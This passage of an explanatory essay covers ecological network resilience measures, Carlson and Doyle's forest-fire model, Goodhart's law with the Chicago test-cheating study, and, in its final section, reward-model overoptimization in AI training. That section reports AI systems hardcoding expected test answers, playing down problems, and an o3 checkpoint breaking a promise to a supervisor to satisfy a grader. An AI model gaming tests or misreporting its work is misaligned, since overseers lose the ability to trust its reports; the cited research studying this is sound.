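| 45, 5, 5, 45 | 53.1 | 93.8 | 146.9 | 0.36 |
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | 27.8 | 144.4 | 172.2 | 0.16 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

In the first network, knowing a unit's source is enough to know where it will go, but in the last network it doesn't help predict the destination at all.

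Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying sustainability*, give an example from the cypress swamps of southern Florida, where carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. The total flow is 102.6 milligrams of carbon per square meter per year, with an ascendency of 53.9 and an overhead of 121.3, so *a* is 0.31. The fish waste the least carbon. If they crowded out the turtles and snakes, the total flow would rise to 121.8 and ascendency would almost double, but overhead would fall to zero. A virus that killed the fish would then cut the alligators off from the prawns. If the turtles and snakes were still there when the virus struck, and ate more prawns, the total flow might drop only to 99.7. Overhead would fall to 68.2, because the system would have used some of its reserve to keep the carbon moving.

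Ulanowicz and colleagues assumed that turtles and snakes could take over from the fish, and the example depends on that assumption. Overhead is calculated from what each pathway carries now, so it does not measure whether a pathway could carry more. A side pathway that carries 10 units might be able to carry 50 or might already be full.

Overhead differs from Bateson's flexibility in how it treats idle capacity. In the paper printed by Radical Software, Bateson wrote that flexibility is to specialization as entropy is to negentropy, or roughly as disorder is to order, and Ulanowicz splits capacity in much the same way. But Bateson's telephone exchange was most flexible when all its lines were idle, whereas an idle exchange has no overhead by Ulanowicz's formula. Similarly, a standby generator adds nothing to a power grid's overhead until somebody switches it on.

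The trade-off between ascendency and overhead is also partly a matter of definition. Their shares of capacity always add up to 1, so one share can grow only if the other shrinks. But their absolute amounts can grow together, since doubling every flow doubles both.

### The window of vitality

A network with no ascendency has no organization, and one with no overhead has nothing to fall back on. Ulanowicz and colleagues reasoned that lasting systems must lie somewhere in between, and they wanted a score that was zero at both ends. They proposed

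*F* = −*e* × *a* × ln *a*,

where *e* is about 2.718. This "fitness" reaches its highest value, 1, when *a* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

Ulanowicz and colleagues took the shape of the curve from information theory, not from any record of which ecosystems survived. Another researcher had suggested multiplying ascendency by overhead, which would put the best balance at *a* = 0.5. Ulanowicz and colleagues objected that there was no obvious reason for the best balance to fall there, but admitted that 1/*e* was no better justified. They therefore replaced *a* with *a*ᵇ, where the adjustable number *b* moves the peak to *e*^(−1/*b*), and hoped to estimate *b* from data.

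Every curve in this family peaks somewhere between 0 and 1. Bateson's claim about optima is therefore built into the method, and no collection of food webs could be evidence against it.

The data did not fix *b*, so Ulanowicz and colleagues estimated it indirectly. They converted ascendency and overhead into two more familiar quantities:

*n* = 2^(*A*/*T*) and *c* = 2^(Φ/2*T*).

In a food web, *n* is roughly the number of steps that a typical bit of carbon takes before it leaves, and *c* is the effective number of links per species. The real food webs that were plotted all fell inside a rectangle, named the "window of vitality", with *n* between 2 and 4.5 and *c* between 1 and about 3.

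They could give reasons for three of its sides. With *c* below 1, the network would split into separate pieces. An ecosystem needs at least two complementary processes, such as plants building up matter and other organisms breaking it down, so *n* must be at least 2. The upper limit on *c* comes from a mathematical argument that networks with many strong links tend to be unstable. They chose the upper limit on *n*, 4.5, arbitrarily, because no web in their data came close to 5.

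As the safest guess, they put the optimum in the middle of the window, where *n* is 3.25 and *c* is about 2 (the paper prints 1.25, apparently by mistake). This gives

*a* = log₂ 3.25 / (log₂ 3.25 + 2 log₂ 2) = 1.70/3.70 = 0.46.

The middle of the window depends on the scale used. Ascendency and overhead are logarithms, and on a logarithmic scale the middle is at *a* = 0.50. The window is also very wide. Along its lower edge, where *c* = 1, there is no overhead, so *a* = 1 and the fitness score is zero.

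The advice this method gives depends on exactly where the peak is. Ulanowicz and colleagues tried it on Cone Spring, a small, well-studied ecosystem with an *a* of 0.418. Since this was below 0.46, they concluded that its main pathway, from plants to dead matter to bacteria, could safely grow. They then added 8,000 kilocalories per square meter per year to each link in this pathway to simulate nutrient pollution. This raised *a* to 0.529, and small side flows became the most valuable ones to increase. But if the peak is at 0.37, the spring was already too tightly channelled before any pollution, and the original advice was backwards. Ulanowicz and colleagues warned that if they had set the optimum too high, warnings would come too late.

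### Where the food webs cluster

The evidence comes from 48 food webs that *Quantifying the complexity of flow networks* (Zorach and Ulanowicz, 2003) used to count the roles in a network. *Increasing Entropy* (Ulanowicz, 2009) plotted them on the version of the curve that peaks at 0.37. Most lay near the peak. The few that lay well to the right of it all came from studies that had divided the ecosystem into only four to eight groups. The 17 webs with more than 12 groups had fitness scores of at least 0.954.

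That score is weak evidence because the curve is nearly flat at the top, so any *a* between about 0.26 and 0.48 scores that high. Ulanowicz (2021), in *Socio-Ecological Networks*, gives the center of the same 17 webs as about 0.40. The webs leave much of the possible range empty and are clearly more ordered than networks with randomly drawn flows, which have an *a* close to 0. So there is a real pattern, although 17 webs is a small sample.

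The outliers suggest that some of the pattern depends on how ecologists draw their diagrams. Suppose two plants each feed both of two grazers, which each feed both of two predators, and all eight flows are 25 units. Ascendency is 200 and capacity is 600, so *a* is 0.33, close to the peak. If an ecologist groups the species into plants, grazers and predators, the diagram has only two flows of 100. Ascendency and capacity are then both 200, so *a* is 1 and fitness is zero, although nothing in the ecosystem has changed. Real studies have to group some species, because nobody can measure what every kind of bacterium eats.

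Even a tight cluster would not show that 0.37 or 0.40 was the best value. Ulanowicz's explanation is that ecosystems too far from the balance fall apart or get pushed back toward it. The ecologist Robert Christian told him that in a large set of randomly assembled food webs, the stable ones approached an *a* very close to 1/*e*, which might support this explanation. But if unstable networks disappear and leave the balanced ones behind, stability alone could produce the cluster, even if the surviving webs were no better than others at coping with a new disease or a drought. Natural selection probably doesn't explain the cluster, since food webs do not usually reproduce.

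The small network of two sources and two users shows that the version with the highest fitness score may not have the best chance of survival. Its fitness is almost exactly 1 with side flows of 5, but only 0.80 with side flows of 10. Suppose that each user needs at least 8 units and the first source fails. If the other flows stay the same, the first user gets 5 units in the higher-scoring network and dies, but gets 10 in the other and survives. The fitness curve leaves out Bateson's limits of tolerance, such as this 8-unit minimum, which determine who survives.

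A better test would be to follow many food webs through droughts, diseases or invasions and check whether those near the peak lost fewer species. It would have to include webs that collapsed, whereas the existing collection contains only ecosystems that survived long enough to be studied.

### Money, trade and power grids

Ulanowicz and colleagues suspected that the world economy had become too efficient. One of them, Bernard Lietaer, was a Belgian currency expert who had worked at his country's central bank. Lietaer, Ulanowicz and colleagues (2010) argued in *Is Our Monetary Structure a Systemic Cause for Financial Instability?* that the monopoly of national currencies, which people defend because it makes markets efficient, makes the financial system unstable. They compared this monopoly to a monoculture and favored letting other currencies circulate alongside the national one, just as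 alligators eat turtles and snakes as well as fish.

Swiss businesses have had such a currency since 1934. Members of the WIR network can pay each other in its credits instead of francs. The economist James Stodder found that they tended to use it more when the Swiss economy was doing badly, as they should if it works as a spare pathway. But the WIR is tiny compared with the franc, and it is hard to tell how much it has steadied the Swiss economy.

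The 2009 paper was more cautious than the 2010 paper about extending the theory. It warned that ecosystems, economies and genetic networks might each have a different value of *b*, and left open whether, and how well, the ecological analysis applied to economies. Without a value of *b* for economies, nobody can say whether a banking system is on the efficient side of its optimum. The measure also leaves out much of what protects a bank. Overhead is calculated from flows, so it excludes capital and cash reserves, which are stocks. A bank that runs out of either can fail however many currencies its customers use.

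Researchers have since applied the measures to trade. Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2013) applied them to flows of economic resources in *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks*. *Quantifying the dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks* (2025) treats each economy as a node and its food exports as flows. "Efficiency" in this work means that trade is concentrated in few channels. A country that buys all its wheat from one exporter counts as efficient even if another exporter is cheaper. In the swamp, the most concentrated route also wasted the least carbon, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

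Designers who aim for a ratio of 1/*e* need to know that a network can reach it. Wei and Zhou (2026) proved in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks* that networks of every size from three nodes upward can reach this ratio. A two-node network cannot, because each node can send its output only to the other, so *a* is always 1.

The proof for larger networks blends two extreme networks. In a ring, each node sends everything to the next one, and *a* is 1. In a complete network, every node sends equal amounts to all the others, and *a* is well below 1/*e* (about 0.23 with three nodes). As the complete network is gradually turned into the ring, *a* changes continuously, so it must equal 1/*e* at some point. With seven nodes this happens when the mixture is about 73 percent ring, and in very large networks at about 54 percent. The mixed network has a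 few busy main channels and many thin side channels.

Wei and Zhou take the value 1/*e* from Ulanowicz and prove that networks can have this ratio, but their proof doesn't address whether networks should have it. They describe their work as a mathematical foundation rather than an engineering tool.

In 2019 Varuneshwar Panyam and colleagues redesigned model power grids to resemble food webs, and in simulations the new grids coped better when components failed. This is better evidence than a cluster of observed values because the simulations included failures. However, a grid with more lines would usually cope better anyway. To show that the ratio itself matters, engineers would have to compare the food-web designs with other ways of spending the same money on new lines.

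Ulanowicz also cites the supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. He says companies had built them around the most efficient and profitable routes. Some companies did lack a second supplier, but demand for masks and many other goods also rose far above normal. A second route would not have helped where all the factories were already at full capacity.

### Tuned to the expected fire

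Ulanowicz's measures do not include the shocks that a network might face. Shocks are central to highly optimized tolerance, a theory that the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle introduced in 1999. Its main idea is that a system can become very robust against the dangers its designers expect and, for the same reason, fragile to others.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle modeled a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If trees are scattered at random, planting more raises the yield only up to a point. Beyond a critical density of about 59 percent, most of the trees are connected, and a single spark can burn them all.

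Carlson and Doyle then planted trees one at a time, always on the square that would raise the expected yield the most. The forest grew far past the critical density, and yields rose above 0.9. The empty squares formed firebreaks, which enclosed smaller clumps of trees where sparks were more common.

A smaller example shows what such a forest gives up. An owner has 60 trees in the west and 60 in the east, and enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight blocks. Nine in ten sparks land in the west. The best plan is six blocks of 10 trees in the west and two of 30 in the east. A fire then burns an average of 12 trees (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30). With eight equal blocks, it would burn 15.

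| Where sparks land | Average loss, tuned forest | Average loss, equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent in the west, as expected | 12 | 15 |
| Half in each part | 20 | 15 |
| 90 percent in the east | 28 | 15 |

As long as the sparks fall as expected, the tuned forest does better every year, and its records don't show the danger. This is very close to Bateson's claim about flexibility. But the owner of the tuned forest has put his protection where it is no use against the new fires, rather than using up a reserve, since his forest has as many trees and blocks as the other one. Bateson's comparison to an acrobat who needs his arms free therefore fits better than his comparison to a budget. The model doesn't support Bateson's claim about optima, because nothing in it is toxic in any amount.

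A maximizer could say that the owner should have allowed for a change in the sparks. If he expects the pattern to reverse with probability *q*, the tuned forest loses 12 + 16*q* trees on average, so equal blocks are better once *q* is above 3/16, or about 19 percent. This is good advice for a change he can imagine, but for other surprises Carlson and Doyle mention the common engineering practice of settling for less than the peak yield. Fishery managers similarly keep more fish in the water than the maximum catch requires.

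Carlson and Doyle's theory also conflicts with one of Ulanowicz's ideas. He suggested that living systems sit near a critical point, and that a system that becomes too ordered will collapse repeatedly until it returns to that point. The forest in Carlson and Doyle's model stays far above the critical density, yet its fires are smaller on average than those in a random forest with fewer trees. It becomes dangerous only when sparks land in unexpected places or a firebreak has a flaw. If real systems are like this, a high degree of order does not by itself mean that a collapse is coming.

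Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not meant to represent any real system and has little to do with managing forests. Critics have attacked the theory's explanation of why failure sizes in so many systems follow a power law, with many small failures and a few enormous ones. *Re-inventing Willis* points out that in a later, more general version of the theory, Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to derive this one. The argument about fragility does not depend on a power law, since the example with eight blocks contains none.

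Living things have the same fragility. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) observes that a complex organism may withstand large changes in its surroundings but die easily if a toxin or microbe damages the mechanism that regulates it. Carlson and Doyle add that computer networks keep working when they lose a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On the new rocket, one number grew too large for the space the programmers had given it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

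## How does loss of flexibility differ from Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law describes what happens when people pursue a measure so hard that it no longer reflects what they wanted to know. Loss of flexibility can happen even when the measure stays accurate. The owner of the tuned forest wanted trees and counted them correctly, but he was still unprepared when the sparks moved east. Both ideas are warnings about targets, and writers often confuse them, but they call for different remedies.

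### Money, burglars and universities

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and a colleague found that the amount of money people held in Britain followed incomes and interest rates quite closely. The Bank used this finding to argue for ending its direct limits on bank lending, since officials could apparently control the money supply with interest rates alone. They lifted the limits in 1971, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years.

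The relationship failed for "broad money", a measure that includes deposits that earn interest. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that broad money grew much faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought the reform itself was a large part of the cause, because it encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest. Some borrowers could apparently profit by depositing the money they borrowed. A firm that borrowed 1 million pounds at 9 percent and deposited it at 10 percent would make 10,000 pounds a year, and broad money would rise by 1 million pounds although the firm had produced nothing extra. A narrower measure of money kept its old relationship with incomes and interest rates.

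Goodhart noticed that the same thing had happened in most developed countries, and that the measure each central bank preferred was almost always the one that broke down worst. He joked about this in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original law, that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

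The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s, while studying how governments evaluate social programs. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, superiors judged American police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. The figures became less accurate, and the courts became more lenient toward people who admitted more crimes.

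The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the growing number of official audits of British universities. She described the "runaway character" of these assessments, a phrase Bateson might have used.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They expected such effects to matter more as AI made optimization more powerful. They describe four mechanisms, which could arise when a basketball coach who wants good players selects them by height.

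| Mechanism | How the proxy fails | The coach's version |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects error | The tallest applicant is probably not the best player |
| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | The coach buys his players high-heeled shoes |
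| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Applicants lie about their height |

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. In the simplest model, a score is the sum of true ability and random error. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, applicants who score 20 points above average are, on average, 10 points above average in ability, and those who score 40 above are 20 above. The top scorer is probably less able than the score suggests, but the employer should still hire that person. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is not really Goodhart's law, and in this model the relationship between score and ability indeed never collapses.

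*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model with different kinds of error and shows that the outcome can be worse. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme ability, a higher score among the top scorers goes with *lower* ability, so stricter selection does harm.

The other mechanisms can destroy the relationship even when there is no random error. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal example is a planner who puts up so many windmills in a windy area that they change the wind he was counting on. Their adversarial example is a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them.

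### Cheating in Chicago

Chicago's public schools are a well-documented example of a measure failing while the schools lost little of their ability to teach. Pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every May. The scores had few consequences until 1996, when the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that didn't improve could lose its entire staff. The district also began to require minimum scores for pupils to move up from third, sixth and eighth grade.

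Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had raised test scores by cheating, for instance by changing pupils' answer sheets. They had the answers that pupils in third to seventh grade gave to every question between 1993 and 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once per year.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. A class whose teacher has altered the answers should make a large gain one year and a small gain or a loss the next, because the first year's scores overstate what the children learned. Altered sheets may also contain long blocks of identical answers, or show pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can appear by chance, and in most classes the two were only weakly related. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, unusual jumps in scores were far more common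 than that weak relationship predicted, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. For example, if the relationship predicts unusual jumps in 60 of 1,000 classes with suspicious answers, but 110 have them, teachers probably cheated in about 50 of them.

This method detected cheating in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes each year, depending on how strictly Jacob and Levitt defined "suspicious". The estimate is probably too low, because when they simulated cheating by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. It detected no cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes.

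The best evidence came in 2002, when the district let them retest more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the official test. The table gives reading gains, in points, since the previous spring.

| Classes | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
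| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average official gain across the city was 14.3 points. Pupils in the most suspicious classes had therefore learned about as much as other children, and cheating had doubled their apparent progress. The classes with ordinary gains and suspicious answers had learned much less than average, and weak teachers may have cheated to hide this. *Catching Cheating Teachers*, a companion paper on the retest, adds that the method could distinguish cheating from outstanding teaching.

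Cheating rose with the stakes. In classes one standard deviation below average, the chance of cheating on a given test rose by about 0.43 percentage points in response to the probation policy and 0.65 in response to the promotion rule. The average rate was only 1.1 percent, so these are large increases. Classes well above average showed no significant change, as expected, since few of them were at risk.

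A teacher who changes answer sheets can still teach as well as before. The district lost information, and some children presumably moved up a grade without the help they needed. But the district could recover the information within weeks by giving a supervised test. Jacob and Levitt thought safeguards like those used for college entrance exams could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

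Other responses to the tests are harder to reverse. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools moved teaching time away from untested subjects and put more pupils in special education. Science lessons, like the flowers in the garden, are a good that the measure leaves out, and closer supervision of the reading test will not restore them. Jacob and Levitt also cite several studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement, so cheating by itself doesn't show that the policy failed.

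### A doctor who is never idle

A system can also lose flexibility when the measure is accurate and people want what it measures. Suppose an emergency clinic has one doctor, who works day and night and takes an average of ten minutes per patient. The managers want to treat as many patients as possible, and they count the patients accurately.

Let *S* be the average treatment time, *u* the share of the doctor's time spent treating patients, and *W* the average time a patient spends in the clinic, including treatment. Assume that patients arrive at random and that the doctor sees them in order of arrival. Assume also that the time a patient has already spent with the doctor doesn't help predict how much is left.

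A new patient finds an average of *N* others in the clinic. Each of them needs one more treatment time on average, and then the new patient needs one too, so

*W* = *NS* + *S*.

*N* also equals the arrival rate multiplied by *W*. Since the arrival rate multiplied by *S* is *u*, it follows that *NS* = *uW*. Substituting this gives *W* = *uW* + *S*, or

*W* = *S* / (1 − *u*).

| Share of doctor's time in use | Patients treated per hour | Average time in clinic, in treatment times | Average time in clinic |
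|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4.8 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 95 percent | 5.7 | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 99 percent | 5.94 | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Going from 95 to 99 percent adds about one patient every four hours and makes everyone's stay five times as long. The last few tons of the fishing quota likewise reduced the fish stock's margin of safety disproportionately.

The clinic also loses its ability to cope with a surge. Suppose an outbreak brings 20 percent more patients. If the doctor was busy 80 percent of the time before the outbreak, she is now busy 96 percent of the time and can still keep up, although patients may eventually spend more than four hours in the clinic. If she was already busy 95 percent of the time, patients arrive faster than she can treat them, and the queue grows by about 20 people a day until the outbreak ends. The managers might have considered a stay of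 three hours and twenty minutes acceptable, but their records from ordinary weeks would not have shown how the clinic would do in an outbreak.

The formula is for a single doctor. If two doctors share one queue, the average time is *S*/(1 − *u*²), or about 10 treatment times at 95 percent and 50 at 99. A large hospital can therefore run fuller than a small clinic, but it also has long waits if it gets close enough to its limit. The delays come from variation in when patients arrive and how long they take to treat. If a patient arrived exactly every ten minutes and took exactly ten minutes to treat, the doctor could work all the time and nobody would wait. Hospitals can do this to some extent with planned operations such as hip replacements, but not with emergencies such as heart attacks. The same arithmetic applies to a computer server that handles requests arriving at random.

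### Where the failures overlap

Loss of spare capacity can cause an extremal Goodhart failure. Suppose the managers have only seen the clinic at 50 to 80 percent use, where patients spend 2 to 5 treatment times there. A straight line through these two values predicts 6.5 treatment times at 95 percent use and 6.9 at 99, but the true figures are 20 and 100. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency", in which a simple rule works in the usual range but fails when people push beyond it. They distinguish it from a "change in regime", in which the process is different beyond some boundary. The clinic reaches such a boundary at 100 percent use, where the queue no longer settles at any average length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that sharp changes make extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

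Extremal failures can also happen without any loss of spare capacity. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A better gauge would solve that problem, but measuring waiting times more accurately would not shorten a queue caused by a lack of spare capacity.

An accurate measure can also lead managers to remove reserves. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds that each cost 500 dollars a day, occupied or not. With 80 patients, the daily cost is 625 dollars per patient. If the managers close 15 beds, this cost falls to 531 dollars, and the saving is real. But if ten more patients arrive in a bad week, the hospital has to turn five of them away.

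A single decision can cause both failures. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes hospitals with a target for emergency department waiting times. Staff hold patients in ambulances outside, where they wait just as long but are left out of the official figures. This corrupts the measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, and it reduces flexibility because the occupied ambulances cannot respond to other calls.

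Northern cod suffered in both ways too. The trawlers' catch rates stopped tracking the stock, and heavy fishing left the stock with little margin for bad years. With better surveys, scientists could have corrected their estimates sooner, but the stock would have regained its margin only if managers had then cut the catch.

### What a better measure can fix

A better measure is the right remedy for most Goodhart failures, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that any inexact measure leaves some regressional error. Supervised tests, for example, gave Chicago a more accurate picture of what children knew. But the clinic's managers already know how many patients they treat, and counting them more carefully would not give the doctor any spare time.

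They would do better to measure spare capacity as well. When the doctor's use rises from 80 to 95 percent, free time falls by three quarters, from 20 percent to 5, even though the rise in use looks modest. A hospital could also report how many more patients it could take tomorrow.

But once officials reward hospitals for spare capacity, Goodhart's law applies to the measure of spare capacity too. A hospital can list a bed as available when it has no nurse to staff it. An unannounced drill could expose this, much as the retest exposed the cheating in Chicago. People who want to protect flexibility may need to check their measures more carefully than people who only want output, because a false reserve looks the same as a real one until somebody tries to use it.

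A maximizer would say that spare capacity is just one more term missing from the objective, and that an optimizer will drive it to its minimum as it does with any omitted good. The clinic shows how far this is right. Suppose that treating a patient is worth 25 units and that each patient in the clinic costs 1 unit per ten minutes, for discomfort and risk. The doctor treats an average of *u* patients every ten minutes, and the average number in the clinic is *u*/(1 − *u*), so the value of each ten minutes is

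*V* = 25*u* − *u*/(1 − *u*).

This fuller objective is 16 at 80 percent use, 4.75 at 95 and −74.25 at 99, and it peaks at 80. Maximizing it leads the managers to leave the doctor idle a fifth of the time, without needing Bateson's argument. If outbreaks come every winter, they can use past winters to work out how much more spare time to allow.

But unlike the flowers in the garden, spare capacity can matter even if nobody wants it for its own sake. Suppose the managers adopt the fuller objective and choose 80 percent, but then an outbreak brings 30 percent more patients and the doctor cannot keep up. The managers were wrong about how many patients would come. They did not leave a good out of their objective, because it already includes the number of patients treated and the time they spend waiting, and nothing else suffers. The owner of the tuned forest made the same kind of mistake with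 an objective that included only trees, which were all he wanted.

The maximizer can answer that the managers' estimate of *V* was itself a proxy, and that it failed when conditions moved outside the range they knew. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal category is broad enough to include this. On that reading, loss of flexibility is often a kind of Goodhart failure, and there is no sharp logical distinction between the two. In practice, though, they differ in how they can be remedied. To fix this failure with a better measure, the managers would have to predict the size of the next outbreak, whereas a second doctor on call would help even if their prediction was wrong.

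## What happens when AI training pushes a proxy too far?

Developers who train AI models can run into both problems. Their measure may stop tracking what they want, and the training may remove options that the measure doesn't include.

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how OpenAI turned such a model into an assistant in 2022. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate and compared pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then wrote many new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the reward model as a proxy for human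 judgment because they cannot pay people to score every answer.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as developers optimize harder for such a proxy. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used a small model's scores to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

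They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. Their distance, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new answers have become. At a distance of 2 the divergence is 4, so a typical answer is about *e*⁴, or 55, times as likely as before. For best-of-*n* sampling,

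*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The gold reward, *R*, closely followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*A* − *Bd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(*A* − *B* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

*A* and *B* are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *A*/(2*B*), and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = *e*^(*A*/*B* − 1). Here is an invented example of best-of-*n* sampling with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.25.

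| Answers to choose from | Distance | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With 24 million answers to choose from, the proxy's favorite is no better than the first answer the model happened to write.

The gold scores themselves fell, so the decline is not just a product of the quadratic curve, unlike the one for the students' practice hours. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

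The researchers attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers becoming unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, for example, the proxy learns to favor length. Strong selection then produces answers longer than any the proxy saw in training, and the extra length no longer helps. Bell-curve errors, like those in the job applicant example, would only have slowed the rise in gold reward. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem milder. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

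The optimum on these curves is an amount of optimization. A higher gold score is better by definition, so this experiment, like the vegetable garden, supports only Bateson's warning about maximizing single variables.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It may share blind spots with the smaller models, and people themselves sometimes prefer answers that merely look right. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

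### Learning what the grader wants

Developers now also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes tests. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing than the original training on text. Tests are harder to fool than a reward model, but they are still proxies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code or play down problems to score well.

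Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it has learned a grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

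To separate the grader's preferences from the users', the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write in the grader's preferred style, the model follows the grader more than the users.

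Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, though the increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become better at learning from documents.

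They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Only the documents about an honest grader changed its behavior. Its honesty varies far more than the early checkpoint's, so in one sense it is very adaptable, but it responds to the wrong signal, like the hearts of the rats without a pressure reflex.

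The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. However, Højmark and colleagues found a larger shift toward the grader in two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

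### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can also spread habits that nobody chose to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which selection multiplies each answer's weight, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if selection tends to favor answers with the trait.

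Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers sound confident, and 60 percent of those are correct. The rest sound hesitant, and 40 percent of those are correct. One round of training doubles the weight of every correct answer. The average weight is then 1.48, and the covariance between weight and sounding confident is 0.048. The share of confident answers therefore rises by 0.048/1.48, from 40 percent to about 43, even though the reward depended only on correctness.

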